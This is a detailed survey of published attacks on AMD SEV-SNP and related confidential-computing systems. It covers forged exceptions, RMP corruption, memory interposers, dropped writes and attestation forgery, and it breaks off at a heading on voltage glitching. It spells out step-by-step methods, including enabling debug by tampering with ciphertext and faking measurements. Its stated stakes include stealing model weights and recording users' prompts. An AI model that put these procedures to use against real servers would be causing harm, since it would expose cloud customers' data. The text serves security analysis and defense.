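SEV-ES introduced an exception that lets a guest share selected register values with the hypervisor. The guest's handler uses the stated reason for the exception to decide which values to share. *WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the hypervisor injects this exception itself and makes up the reason. The handler didn't check whether the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception.

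A program might load a secret key into a register to compare it with a key the user entered. The host injects the exception just before the comparison and pretends that the program has called the hypervisor. The handler copies the secret key into the shared page, where the host can read it. The host can also send back the user's key, which the handler puts in the register, so the program compares the user's key with itself.

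The researchers could read or write any part of the guest kernel's memory by combining many forged exceptions. Each 8-byte read or write took 34 exceptions, and they managed about nine of these operations per second. On an EPYC 9124, they stole the keys to an encrypted web connection in about six seconds, disabled the guest's firewall in under three, and inserted code that opened a root shell (a command line with full administrator privileges) in about 11. They used page-fault tracing to get the timing right and didn't need single-stepping.

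### Defenses against injected events

Linux developers had a fix for interrupt 128 by December 2023. It turns off support for 32-bit programs by default in SEV guests. TDX guests keep this support, and their kernel instead checks whether each interrupt came from outside, which adds about 460 clock cycles to a genuine request. Schlüter and colleagues tried a similar check on SEV-SNP, but it added about 10,000 cycles and missed interrupts that the hypervisor delivered by another route.

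The fix didn't cover the false arithmetic errors, which remained possible on AMD's chips in March 2024. A kernel would have to examine the interrupted calculation, and sometimes repeat it, to know whether an error was real. Zhang and colleagues wrote in *StackWarp* that Heckler and WeSee had both since been mitigated, but didn't say how.

SEV-SNP has always had two optional modes that limit how a hypervisor delivers events. One of them, restricted injection, lets the hypervisor inject only one type of exception, which signals the guest to check a shared queue for new events. The guest can then reject suspicious events, but the mode itself doesn't filter them. A hostile host can put interrupt 128 in the queue, and the AMD software that Schlüter and colleagues examined would have passed it on.

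Alternate injection adds a small, more privileged program inside the guest that receives events and passes them to the main operating system. That program could drop the dangerous ones, but AMD didn't require it to.

Neither mode was practical for ordinary Linux users in early 2024. The researchers' server had the hardware for both, but they found no open-source implementation of restricted injection for the host's kernel that they could test. Hypervisors and guest systems didn't support alternate injection. Linux developers had also strongly objected to Microsoft's patches for restricted injection, because a second event arriving at the wrong moment might corrupt the guest's stack. One earlier system that ran an intermediary inside the guest reduced the throughput of common server programs by 57% to 85%.

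Secure AVIC, which AMD was still developing at the time, moves the filtering into hardware. The guest specifies which interrupts the hypervisor may send, and the processor blocks the others. Schlüter and colleagues considered it a good candidate for a full fix because it doesn't depend on intermediary software.

### Why these attacks are worse than leaks

Constant-time code, which defends against many side channels, doesn't stop these attacks. The host can still change the result of a password check that takes the same time for every input. Ciphertext hiding doesn't help either, because none of these attacks depends on reading ciphertext.

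Corrupting a guest also makes it practical to steal large files. Reading memory through WeSee alone would take about five months per gigabyte of model weights, but an attacker with a root shell can copy the weights over the network at normal speed. The attacker can also record users' prompts or change the model's outputs.

Attestation wouldn't reveal the takeover. The hash in the report covers only the memory the guest started with, so a compromised guest can still request a valid report with the expected hash. Customers therefore have to rule out the known attacks in advance. They can require microcode patched against CacheWarp and StackWarp before sending any secrets, and they can install the Linux fix for interrupt 128 themselves because it is in the guest's kernel.

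## Corrupting the memory ownership table at start-up

CacheWarp, StackWarp and the injected interrupts corrupt a guest while the RMP works as AMD intended. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that corrupt the RMP itself or bypass its checks. Each lets the host read and change a guest's memory at will.

### A table that protects itself

The RMP is too big to fit on the processor chip, so AMD keeps it in ordinary memory, where a hostile host could try to overwrite it. To guard against this, the table also has entries for the pages that hold it, and these entries forbid ordinary writes to those pages. At least one entry protects the page it is stored on.

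Each 16-byte entry covers a 4,096-byte page, so if the entries start at address S, the entry for the page at address x is at S + x/256. An entry is on its own page when

x = S + x/256, which gives x = 256S/255.

For example, if the entries start 255 megabytes into memory, the entry for the page at 256 megabytes is 1 megabyte after the first entry, so it is inside that page.

A host that can change this entry can take over the whole table. The entry's page holds 256 entries, including those for neighboring pages of the table. Once the host can write to that page, it can make those neighboring pages writable, then their neighbors, and so on. (If the self-protecting entry is the first or last on its page, as in this example, the host has to change one more entry.) A server has only one RMP (The Hacker News, 2025), so every confidential VM on it is then exposed.

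The memory ownership table (RMP) can't protect its own memory until it has been set up. When the host asks to turn on SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor checks the server's settings and temporarily blocks writes to the memory reserved for the table. It then fills in the first entries, turns on the RMP checks and removes the block. The Secure Processor's writes reach memory through the chip's internal network, and untrusted firmware configures part of that network.

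### What the host gains

The Secure Processor keeps a guest context page for each guest, containing the guest's launch policy and its measurement (the hash of the software it started with). The Secure Processor encrypts this page with its own key but doesn't check whether anyone has altered the ciphertext. Only the RMP stops the host from altering it.

If the debug bit in the launch policy is on, the hypervisor can ask the Secure Processor to decrypt any page of the guest's memory or write new data there. Customers leave debugging off for real workloads. A host that can write to the context page can turn debugging on later:

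1. The host waits until the customer has checked the attestation report.
2. It changes the ciphertext of the 16-byte block that contains the debug bit. The block now decrypts to junk, so the bit has a 50% chance of being on.
3. It tries a debug command. If the Secure Processor refuses, the host changes the ciphertext again and retries.

The chance of success within n attempts is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 99.9% for 10 attempts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) ran this attack 1,006 times in *FABRICKED* and needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The guest can't detect the failed attempts. A second attestation report wouldn't reliably reveal the change either, because the host can pause the guest, copy its memory and restore the original block before letting it continue.

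This makes it practical to steal model weights directly. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) took at most 0.905 milliseconds to change the block and decrypt one page. At that rate, copying a gigabyte from a guest's memory would take about four minutes, compared with about 41 years for Heracles.

The host can also fake a guest's measurement. It first starts the customer's genuine software and saves the encrypted measurement from the context page. Then it starts a version with a backdoor, places the new context page at the same physical address, and pastes the saved ciphertext over the new measurement. The Secure Processor uses the same key for all context pages until the server reboots, so the pasted measurement decrypts correctly. The host has time to do this because the guest's request for an attestation report goes through the hypervisor.

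The Secure Processor then signs a report that describes the genuine software, so the host doesn't need a stolen signing key. The customer sees the expected measurement and sends the disk key or model weights to the backdoored guest.

All five attacks succeeded every time in the researchers' tests, but they require control of different parts of the server:

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker must control | EPYC chips tested |
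|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Hypervisor | 7313 (Zen 3), 9124 (Zen 4), 9135 (Zen 5) |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | 9135 |
| BreakFAST | 2026 | Hypervisor and a device that can access memory | 9124, 9135 |
| Staleus | June 2026 | Hypervisor | 9124, 9135 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | 9135 |

### RMPocalypse

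AMD's published source code describes two temporary barriers that protect the table while the Secure Processor fills it in. One is supposed to stop the main cores from writing to the table's memory. The other, at the memory controller, stops writes from reaching the memory modules. Schlüter and Shinde found that only the barrier at the memory controller was working.

They had one core write the value 4 to a table entry over and over during initialization, which takes 234 milliseconds. Afterwards, the entry contained 4. They then repeated the test with caching turned off, so that each write went straight to the memory controller. This time the entry contained 0, which showed that the controller was blocking writes. The successful write must have waited in the core's cache:

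1. During initialization, the host writes a false entry, which stays in the cache.
2. The Secure Processor finishes the table, turns on the RMP checks and removes the barrier at the memory controller.
3. The host flushes its cache, and the false entry overwrites the real one in memory.

The RMP checks don't catch the false entry because a core performs them before data enters its cache, not when the cache later copies the data to memory. According to the researchers' website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), a single 8-byte write is enough to compromise the whole table. They also used the attack to restore a guest's earlier register values and insert their own code into a guest's kernel.

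The host has to carry out this attack while the server is initializing SEV-SNP, when no virtual machines are running. An intruder who took over the hypervisor later would have to make the server initialize SEV-SNP again.

Schlüter and Shinde reported the flaw in February 2025, and AMD assigned it CVE-2025-0033. According to SecurityWeek, AMD announced in October that it had sent server makers patches for its EPYC and EPYC Embedded processors. The researchers had suggested either extending the temporary barrier to the caches or flushing every cache while the memory controller was still blocking writes. Flushing looked simpler, but they suspected that the Secure Processor couldn't flush the main cores' caches by itself, in which case the hypervisor would need changes too.

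### Fabricked

AMD builds its EPYC processors from several pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Devices such as USB controllers have physical addresses, just as memory does, so the network needs rules for where to send each request. The Secure Processor sets the rules for memory and locks them before any other code runs. The motherboard maker knows which devices are connected, so its BIOS then sets the rules for devices and asks the Secure Processor to lock those too.

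Schlüter, Wech and Shinde modified a BIOS so that it skipped this request and another one reporting that the boot was complete. The server still started with SEV-SNP on, but the hypervisor could change the device rules.

This should have been harmless, because the RMP is in memory, not on a device. The researchers confirmed that memory requests from the main cores ignored the device rules. But the network checked requests from the Secure Processor against the device rules first, even when they were meant for memory.

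The host can therefore prepare its own version of the RMP and then add a device rule that covers the same addresses but leads nowhere. When the Secure Processor writes the proper table, the network discards the writes without reporting an error. The host removes the false rule after initialization, which leaves its own table in memory.

Fabricked requires a modified BIOS, which limits who can use it. Some motherboards have a separate chip that rejects any BIOS the manufacturer hasn't signed, and this could stop an outside intruder. The chip offers little protection against a cloud provider, because providers often use custom motherboards and SEV-SNP doesn't interact with the chip.

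The researchers couldn't test Zen 3 or Zen 4 chips because they had no suitable motherboard. They also didn't try the attack on rented cloud servers, because providers restrict BIOS changes and a corrupted BIOS might have disabled the machine.

AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and planned to list it as CVE-2025-54510. The researchers disclosed it publicly in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. They recommended that the Secure Processor check that the device rules are locked, or lock them itself, before it initializes SEV-SNP. They also wanted the network to apply the memory rules to the Secure Processor's memory requests, but couldn't tell whether this would require new hardware.

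### Mior

AMD has since fixed Fabricked. Mior also redirects the Secure Processor's writes during initialization, but it works with or without that fix, and the researchers consider it a separate flaw.

Mior sends the writes to the memory of a graphics card that the host controls. The Hacker News reports that the team used a card because it believes the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, and the check would fail if the network discarded the writes. The card stores the values and returns them when they are read, so initialization finishes normally. But part of the real table stays uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.

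The team turned on debugging for a guest that had forbidden it, and used the debug commands to read and write the guest's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, because the Secure Processor gives the host decrypted data. The test in which the team copied a measurement also worked with ciphertext hiding on.

For these tests, the researchers modified the BIOS to leave the network's routing settings unlocked. That suggests AMD's fix for Fabricked did not adopt the earlier paper's recommendation that SEV-SNP start only if those settings are locked. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but they had no setup that let them modify the BIOS for those chips.

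AMD's fix includes new SEV firmware, dated August 12, 2026, which runs on the Secure Processor. AMD planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December, a month after the attack became public. A customer should be able to reject servers with outdated SEV firmware even if the host can fake a measurement, because copying a measurement doesn't change the firmware version tied to the VCEK.

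### BreakFAST

BreakFAST stops part of the server from checking the RMP but leaves the RMP itself intact. Devices such as graphics and network cards can read and write memory without going through a processor core. A component called the IOMMU controls this access, and on an SEV-SNP server it uses the RMP to keep devices out of guests' memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows how the hypervisor can turn this check off.

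The IOMMU's settings are on a control network that connects the components of the chip. Software on the main cores has the lowest privilege there and can't change the settings that matter. The Secure Processor has the highest. The researchers therefore tricked the Secure Processor into making the change, a method called a confused deputy attack:

1. The hypervisor starts a guest of its own, with debugging allowed.
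2. It changes the address of one of the chip's internal components so that it overlaps with a page of that guest's memory.
3. It asks the Secure Processor to write data into the page with a debug command, which is allowed for this guest.
4. The Secure Processor checks the address, finds that it belongs to ordinary memory, and sends the write. The network delivers it to the internal component instead, with the Secure Processor's privileges.

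AMD had published almost nothing about what these components do, so the researchers had to work out which one to target. They chose FASTREG, which exposes a 1-megabyte window onto the control network. A 12-bit setting selects the window, and a 20-bit offset selects a position within it. Together they form a 32-bit address that can reach all 4 gigabytes of the control network's address space.

Turning off the IOMMU's checks took 133 milliseconds on average, and the host needs to do it only once per boot. The researchers then used a GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card to overwrite a guest's context page. They turned on debugging in all 100,000 trials, averaging 2.04 attempts per trial and never needing more than 18. They also copied a measurement.

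BreakFAST doesn't require a modified BIOS, and the hypervisor can use it after the server has booted. The attack may also be able to do more than the paper shows. BreakFAST changed only settings that appeared in AMD's public source code, because others might control parts such as voltage regulators, and changing them could damage the server.

AMD received the report in September 2025, assigned CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, and asked the researchers to delay publication while it developed and distributed patches. Giersfeld and colleagues recommended that the Secure Processor use lower privileges when it writes to memory on the hypervisor's behalf. They also proposed locking the internal components' addresses before any untrusted code runs, and making the network send memory requests only to memory. They couldn't test any of these changes because making them requires access to AMD's firmware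 or hardware.

### Staleus

The Staleus attack makes the Secure Processor and the main cores read different values from the same address. Normally, when the Secure Processor reads or writes memory, the hardware first checks whether a core has a newer copy of the data in its cache. AMD lets some devices skip this check to save time. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor could make the Secure Processor skip it too.

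The setting is in a bridge, a circuit that translates between the Secure Processor's communication protocol and the one used by the rest of the chip. AMD's public processor code didn't document the setting, but the researchers found a description of a similar one in the Linux driver for AMD's Vega graphics chips, which came out in 2017 and use the same type of internal network.

Suppose the host has written 7 to an address, and the 7 is still in a core's cache. The Secure Processor then writes 0 to the same address. The hardware would normally discard the cached 7. With the check turned off, the 0 goes straight to memory and the 7 stays in the cache. When the host later flushes the cache, the 7 overwrites the 0. As in RMPocalypse, the RMP doesn't stop the cached data from reaching memory.

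Conversely, if the host changes a value but keeps the change in its cache, the Secure Processor reads the old value from memory.

Schlüter and Shinde used these mismatches to forge a guest's context page and turn on debugging. They also inserted code into a guest and made the Linux kernel's random number generator less random, which could weaken any keys the guest creates. AMD learned of the flaw in September 2025. According to the attack's website, *Staleus* (2026), AMD accepted that the flaw was within SEV-SNP's threat model, assigned CVE-2025-54509 and issued an advisory.

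### Why Staleus doesn't affect Intel and Arm

Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm's confidential VM system, CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture), because both run their most trusted software on the main cores. AMD uses a separate processor for this role, and Staleus works by making that processor's view of memory inconsistent with the cores' view.

This doesn't rule out other attacks on Intel's or Arm's internal networks. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde couldn't test Fabricked on Intel because Intel doesn't publish how its chips route memory requests. They cite a Google review of whether a malicious BIOS could break TDX. The reviewers found no way to do it, but they complained about missing specifications and source code. Giersfeld and colleagues couldn't determine whether BreakFAST's approach would work on Intel's chips, which have similar control networks and a separate management processor,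 and they had no Arm CCA processor to test.

### Separate bugs or a design weakness

The researchers argue that Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus belong to a wider class they call Interconnect Corruption Attacks. In each one, the hypervisor changes a setting on the chip's internal network, and the Secure Processor continues to operate as if the setting were unchanged. Giersfeld and colleagues blame "multiple systemic weaknesses" in the network, and recommend redesigning how it handles privileges and routing as well as patching individual flaws.

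AMD has responded by fixing the flaws one by one. That is reasonable for RMPocalypse, which exploited a missing barrier and didn't depend on changing the network's settings. The number of attacks is also weaker evidence of a design problem than it might seem, because they all came from one university and several of the researchers worked on more than one attack. They may have found so many related flaws partly because they kept studying the same part of the system.

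Even so, the evidence favors the researchers' view. BreakFAST and Fabricked both worked because the network sent the Secure Processor's memory requests somewhere other than memory. Mior did the same thing despite the fix for Fabricked. The underlying problem is that SEV-SNP depends on the Secure Processor's access to memory, but software that AMD treats as hostile can change how that access works. AMD can lock each dangerous setting as researchers find it, but much of the network is undocumented, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous settings remain.

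The weakness of the context page was also known. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing*, a 2022 review by Google, Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, had already listed an "RMP degradation attack", and Schlüter, Wech and Shinde credit Google's reviewers with the idea of turning on debugging by altering the context page. Randomly altering the page's ciphertext would not have worked if the Secure Processor had checked the page for changes. That check alone would not have protected the guest, because with a writable RMP, Schlüter and Shinde could also insert code into the guest's kernel by moving pages and restoring old ciphertext, without touching the context page.

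## Tampering with the memory hardware

The processor checks the RMP before it sends a request to the memory modules. Anyone with physical access to the server can attack after that check, by making two addresses lead to the same memory cell, recording the encrypted traffic, or stopping a write from arriving. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five such attacks, of which AMD has fixed one. The equipment for these attacks cost from about $10 to $1,000.

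### Old data that still decrypts

Encryption hides data from someone who reads the memory modules, but it doesn't let the processor check whether the data are current. Researchers call the missing guarantee freshness, meaning that reading an address always returns the last value written there.

Suppose a guest stores a 1 at address A while an employee's account is active, and an attacker copies the ciphertext of that 1, X, from the memory module. When the company closes the account, the guest writes 0 and the ciphertext changes to Y. The attacker then replaces Y with X, which doesn't require the encryption key. The memory controller decrypts X with the right key and the right address, gets 1, and the guest lets the former employee in.

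X decrypts correctly only at address A, because the encryption depends on the address, and only for the guest whose key encrypted it. An attacker can therefore restore an earlier value at A but can't write an arbitrary new one.

On SEV-SNP, only the RMP stops the host from writing X back. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, explain that SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Scalable SGX all leave out freshness so that they can protect the large memories of cloud servers. (SGX protects individual programs, called enclaves, and Scalable SGX is its current server version.)

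### BadRAM

Every memory module has a small chip, the SPD chip, that reports the module's size and speed when the server boots. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) altered this chip so that the module reported more memory than it had.

Suppose a 32-gigabyte module reports a capacity of 64 gigabytes. To reach the upper half, the processor sends one extra address bit, which the module ignores because it has no cells there. The addresses at 5 and 37 gigabytes therefore lead to the same cell, but the RMP has a separate entry for each. If the first address belongs to a guest and the second to the host, the RMP allows the host to write to the second, which changes the guest's memory.

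The host can use the second address to save and restore a guest's ciphertext. It can also restore a saved measurement in a guest context page, the same forgery the RMP attacks allowed. heise online's *BadRAM* reports both replayed memory and forged attestation on SEV-SNP. On Intel's technologies, the researchers learned only where protected software was writing. TDX already checked for such modules, according to Kaspersky's *BadRAM*.

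The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker needs to touch the module only once, possibly before it goes into the server, and can do the rest in software. Some attackers don't need physical access. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) says that manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked on some modules to support features such as colored lighting for gaming. An administrator can rewrite an unlocked chip from the operating system. A compromised BIOS could also carry out the attack, because the BIOS sets up the memory.

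### What AMD's alias check catches

AMD fixed BadRAM with firmware updates for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC chips, which use DDR4 and DDR5 memory respectively. The firmware now checks for aliases (pairs of addresses that share a memory cell) while the server boots, instead of relying on the module size reported by the SPD chip.

Firmware can test whether two addresses lead to the same memory cell by writing 1 to the first and 2 to the second, then reading the first again. If the first now contains 2, both addresses lead to the same cell. The firmware that runs the test has to be trusted, since a hostile BIOS could skip it or report a false result.

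Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report includes a flag showing whether the check was completed. A customer can refuse to send secrets to a server if the flag is not set. The check can detect a module that misreports its size at boot, but not one that starts to misbehave after the check.

### Battering RAM

Battering RAM, made public in September 2025, creates the alias after the check has finished. Its interposer contains switches that can change an address on its way to the memory module. During boot, the interposer passes every address through unchanged. The attacker then turns the switches on, so requests for one address arrive at another.

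The board cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind the attack. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server to install it, and control of the host's software. The attack works only on DDR4 memory, so the only SEV-SNP chips it affects are third-generation EPYC.

The researchers achieved more against Intel's Scalable SGX than against SEV-SNP. Keysight (2025) describes how they copied a victim enclave's ciphertext into their own enclave, which then read the victim's data as plaintext. This works because Scalable SGX encrypts all enclaves with the same key. SEV-SNP gives each guest its own key, so ciphertext copied into an attacker's guest would decrypt to meaningless data.

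The attack on SEV-SNP broke attestation by restoring the encrypted measurement of a legitimate guest while a backdoored guest was starting. It didn't read a running victim's memory directly.

AMD's alias check did not stop the attack, which worked on fully patched systems. This is the aliasing attack for which AMD declined to release a mitigation.

### Recording the traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail record memory traffic without altering it. WireTap, published in October 2025, targeted Intel SGX on DDR4 with equipment that cost up to about $1,000, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. The researchers built a dictionary that matched repeated ciphertexts to their plaintext values, a method earlier attacks had used against SEV-SNP from a hostile hypervisor. Intel says an attacker could use this method to obtain SGX attestation keys. WireTap didn't include an attack on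 SEV-SNP.

Later that month, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, and to TDX and SEV-SNP. Its equipment cost under $1,000 and used ordinary electronic parts, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup. The researchers saved money partly by using outdated logic analyzers, which record electrical signals, and had to slow the memory bus so that the analyzers could keep up.

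Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. Recording bus traffic alone would miss most of the useful data, because a value in the processor's cache doesn't cross the bus. With control of the host's kernel, an attacker can push data out of the cache and pause the victim at the right moment.

On SEV-SNP, the researchers extracted a private signing key from OpenSSL, even though its code was constant-time and ciphertext hiding was on. Ciphertext hiding doesn't cover the memory bus, so the interposer still recorded repeated ciphertexts.

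A small leak can be enough to reveal a whole key. The ECDSA signature scheme uses a private key d and a new secret number k for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where h is the hash of the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n.

For example, let n = 11, h = 4, r = 5 and s = 2, and suppose an attacker learns from the repeated ciphertexts that k = 3. Then s·k − h = 2, so 5·d must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. This gives d = 7, since 35 = 3 × 11 + 2. The calculation is just as easy with real keys, which are far longer.

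### The effect on NVIDIA's GPU attestation

TEE.fail also recovered attestation keys from Intel machines, and the researchers used them to undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. A GPU with this feature can sign a report about its own state, but a customer also needs a report from the processor, because the guest running on it controls the GPU and handles the prompts and weights before the GPU receives them.

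With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a report for a protected guest that doesn't exist and present it alongside a genuine GPU report. The researchers didn't have to break the GPU to do this. The customer sees two valid signatures, but according to The Hacker News, the attacker can run AI workloads without any of the protection the customer expects.

The interposer attack that captures Intel's signing key doesn't capture AMD's. Intel signs its reports in an enclave on the main cores, so the key passes through memory that an interposer can watch. AMD signs its reports on the Secure Processor, a separate core with its own internal memory. This protects the key from the interposer attack but not from all others. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root of the signing keys from third-generation EPYC chips using software alone.

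### DDRop

DDR5's redesigned command format blocks the address-changing trick used in Battering RAM. DDRop gets around this by dropping writes. It was the first interposer attack on DDR5 to change what the memory contains, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Memory modules check each command for transmission errors. If a module finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor over a separate wire. DDRop's interposer corrupts a write command and then blocks the alert. The module discards the write, so the old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor continues as if the new value had been stored. CacheWarp had the same effect by discarding a guest's latest writes from the cache, but a microcode patch can't fix DDRop.

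De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 of parts for their board, not counting design and assembly. The board runs at DDR5's full speed, so the server doesn't slow down in a way that might reveal the attack. The attacker must control the host's software and visit the server once, for a few minutes.

The most serious results were on Intel TDX. The TDX module keeps each guest's page tables in encrypted memory and fills every new table with empty entries. The attacker leaves chosen ciphertext in that memory, then drops the writes that should overwrite it. The module then uses the leftover ciphertext as page table entries, which can map any physical address on the server into the attacker's own guest.

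In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this access to corrupt a victim guest's settings. As with the SEV-SNP context page, each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Once it was on, they copied the victim's memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. TDX's stronger mode, which adds a check value to each block of memory, prevented this attack on other guests, but the researchers could still give their own backdoored guest the measurement of a trusted one.

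### Why SEV-SNP suffers less from DDRop

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop has a more limited impact on SEV-SNP than on Intel's design. This is probably because the two designs record memory ownership in different places.

TDX relies on the protected page tables to keep a guest within its own memory, so an attacker who forges an entry can reach memory outside it. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor already controls the nested page tables and the RMP check catches false entries, so forging an entry gives a hostile host no new capability.

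An attacker can still make a guest use old data. DDRop does this through the functions that hypervisors use to move protected memory. When a host moves an SEV-SNP page, the Secure Processor re-encrypts it and writes it to the new address. If the interposer drops that write, the guest would find whatever was at that address before. That could be an older version of the same page, left by an earlier move and still valid under the guest's key.

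This could still do damage, for example by undoing a change to a list of authorized users. The launch policy that forbids page moves should prevent this method, but it wouldn't stop an interposer from dropping the guest's own writes.

### What freshness would cost

A processor could detect old data if it stored more information about each block of memory. The simplest addition is an integrity code, a short check value calculated from the ciphertext, its address and a secret key. An attacker who changes the ciphertext can't calculate the matching code without the key. But an integrity code alone doesn't detect old data, because an attacker who copied both the ciphertext and its code can restore both later, and they will still match.

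The next step is to give each block a counter that goes up with every write, and to include the counter in the calculation. This works only if the attacker can't restore the old counter as well:

| What the memory modules store | Attacker changes the data | Attacker restores old data |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | Decrypts to junk without an error | Accepted |
| Ciphertext and integrity code | Detected | Accepted if the old code is restored too |
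| Ciphertext, code and counter | Detected | Accepted if all three are restored |
| The same, with an integrity tree over the counters | Detected | Detected |

Keeping every counter on the chip would solve the problem, but there are far too many. An integrity tree needs only its top few counters on the chip. It groups counters into nodes and gives each node an integrity code calculated with a counter in its parent node. Parent nodes are protected the same way, up to a root inside the processor.

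Suppose a write raises a block's counter from 7 to 8 in one node of the tree. The parent's counter for that node also rises, from 20 to 21. If an attacker restores the old data and the node that contains the 7, the node's code no longer matches, because it was computed when the parent's counter was 20. The attacker can restore the parent too, but then the mismatch appears one level higher. To remove the last mismatch, the attacker would have to change the root, which never leaves the chip.

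A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks. An 8-byte integrity code for each block adds 12.5% to the storage needed. If each 64-byte tree node holds eight counters, the lowest level of the tree adds another 12.5%, and the levels above it add about 1.8%. The total overhead is about 27%, or roughly 270 gigabytes.

The tree also slows the server down. In this example, it has 11 levels outside the chip, so a single read could require fetching 11 extra nodes before the processor can confirm that the data are current. Processors can cache recently used nodes and stop checking when they reach one, which usually makes the slowdown much smaller. But programs that access scattered parts of a large memory would often miss that cache, and every write also has to update the counters. Heracles estimates that fresh masks would at least halve the memory controller's performance, which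 gives some idea of the scale of the slowdown.

The original version of SGX, now called classic SGX, had a tree like this. It typically protected 128 megabytes, for which the same layout needs only six levels. *Rogue Memory*, a website about BadRAM, says that this type of encryption almost entirely removes the danger from aliasing. Such a tree would also expose DDRop's dropped writes. If the counter were also an input to the encryption, as in classic SGX, repeated values would produce different ciphertexts, and the dictionaries used by WireTap and TEE.fail would stop working.

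*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory, which may add less overhead than building a tree over everything stored there. This would still require new hardware, so it can't help the servers that cloud companies already own.

### How realistic is a physical attacker?

AMD and Intel exclude all the interposer attacks from their threat models. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that position but acknowledges that the attack affects its newer Xeon processors. Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion, arguing that physical attacks require specialized equipment and possession of a running machine, and that the company hosting the hardware should prevent them through operational measures. They think the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

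The researchers who built the interposers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues name as threats data-center insiders, tampering with hardware in transit, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. KU Leuven cites maintenance staff and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team also considers memory modules vulnerable during manufacturing.

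The argument that physical attacks need hard-to-obtain equipment has become weak, since anyone can now download the designs for DDRop's board and order the parts for less than $200. AMD has also already made one exception to its exclusion of physical attacks by fixing BadRAM, although that attack may only require handling a memory module before it is installed.

The argument about access is stronger. An intruder who breaks into a hypervisor remotely can't install an interposer, and an ordinary criminal would have to get past a data center's guards. The provider faces neither obstacle, nor does a government that can give the provider orders.

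Such an adversary would need to modify only one server. The host decides which server runs each guest, so it could send a valuable guest to the machine with the interposer. Attestation wouldn't reveal the tampering to the customer, because a standard report doesn't prove where the server is or show that someone has added a circuit board to it.

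## Stolen signing keys and forged attestation

A customer can't inspect a cloud server, so checks such as requiring patched microcode or ciphertext hiding rely on the signature on the attestation report. Anyone who can produce that signature can forge a report that passes every check. In May 2026, researchers showed that software alone can extract the secret that the signature depends on from the first generation of SEV-SNP chips.

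### From a fused secret to a signature

AMD burns a unique 256-bit secret, the root seed, into each chip's fuses. Each fuse stores one bit, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The chip computes its signing key, the VCEK, from the root seed and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. When AMD fixes a serious flaw, it raises a version number, so the chip gets a new key.

Shen and Qin describe the calculation. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. When the Secure Processor starts, code built permanently into the chip hashes the root seed over and over:

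t₂₅₅ = root seed, and tᵢ₋₁ = H(tᵢ).

H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the bootloader (the first firmware loaded from outside the chip) has version v, the built-in code hashes tᵥ once more and passes on the result, along with tᵥ₋₁ so that the chip can still produce keys for older versions. Before any other firmware runs, the built-in code erases the higher values and blocks further reads of the root seed. The firmware repeats the procedure for its other components and for the microcode, starting each time from the previous result.

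Suppose there were only four versions, 0 to 3, with t₃ as the root seed. A chip running version 1 uses t₁. An attacker who uses a flaw in version 1 to steal t₁ can hash it to get t₀, but can't reverse the hash to get t₂. Once AMD releases version 2, customers can demand a signature from a version 2 key, which the attacker can't produce.

The customer also needs to know that the key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key for each processor family signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each VCEK. The certificate contains the chip's ID and version numbers. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's key server creates each certificate on request, so AMD must be able to compute every chip's public keys itself.

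To check an attestation report, the customer follows the certificates from the VCEK back to AMD's root key and verifies the report's signature. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a trusted copy of the root key, because a network attacker could substitute a false one during a download. The customer then checks the version numbers, measurement, launch policy and platform settings. The signature covers all of these, so changing any of them would invalidate the signature.

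SEV and SEV-ES lacked this protection. Their chips signed with a fixed key that AMD couldn't revoke, so an attacker with a leaked key could forge attestations even after AMD had fixed the flaw that exposed it.

### Voltage glitching

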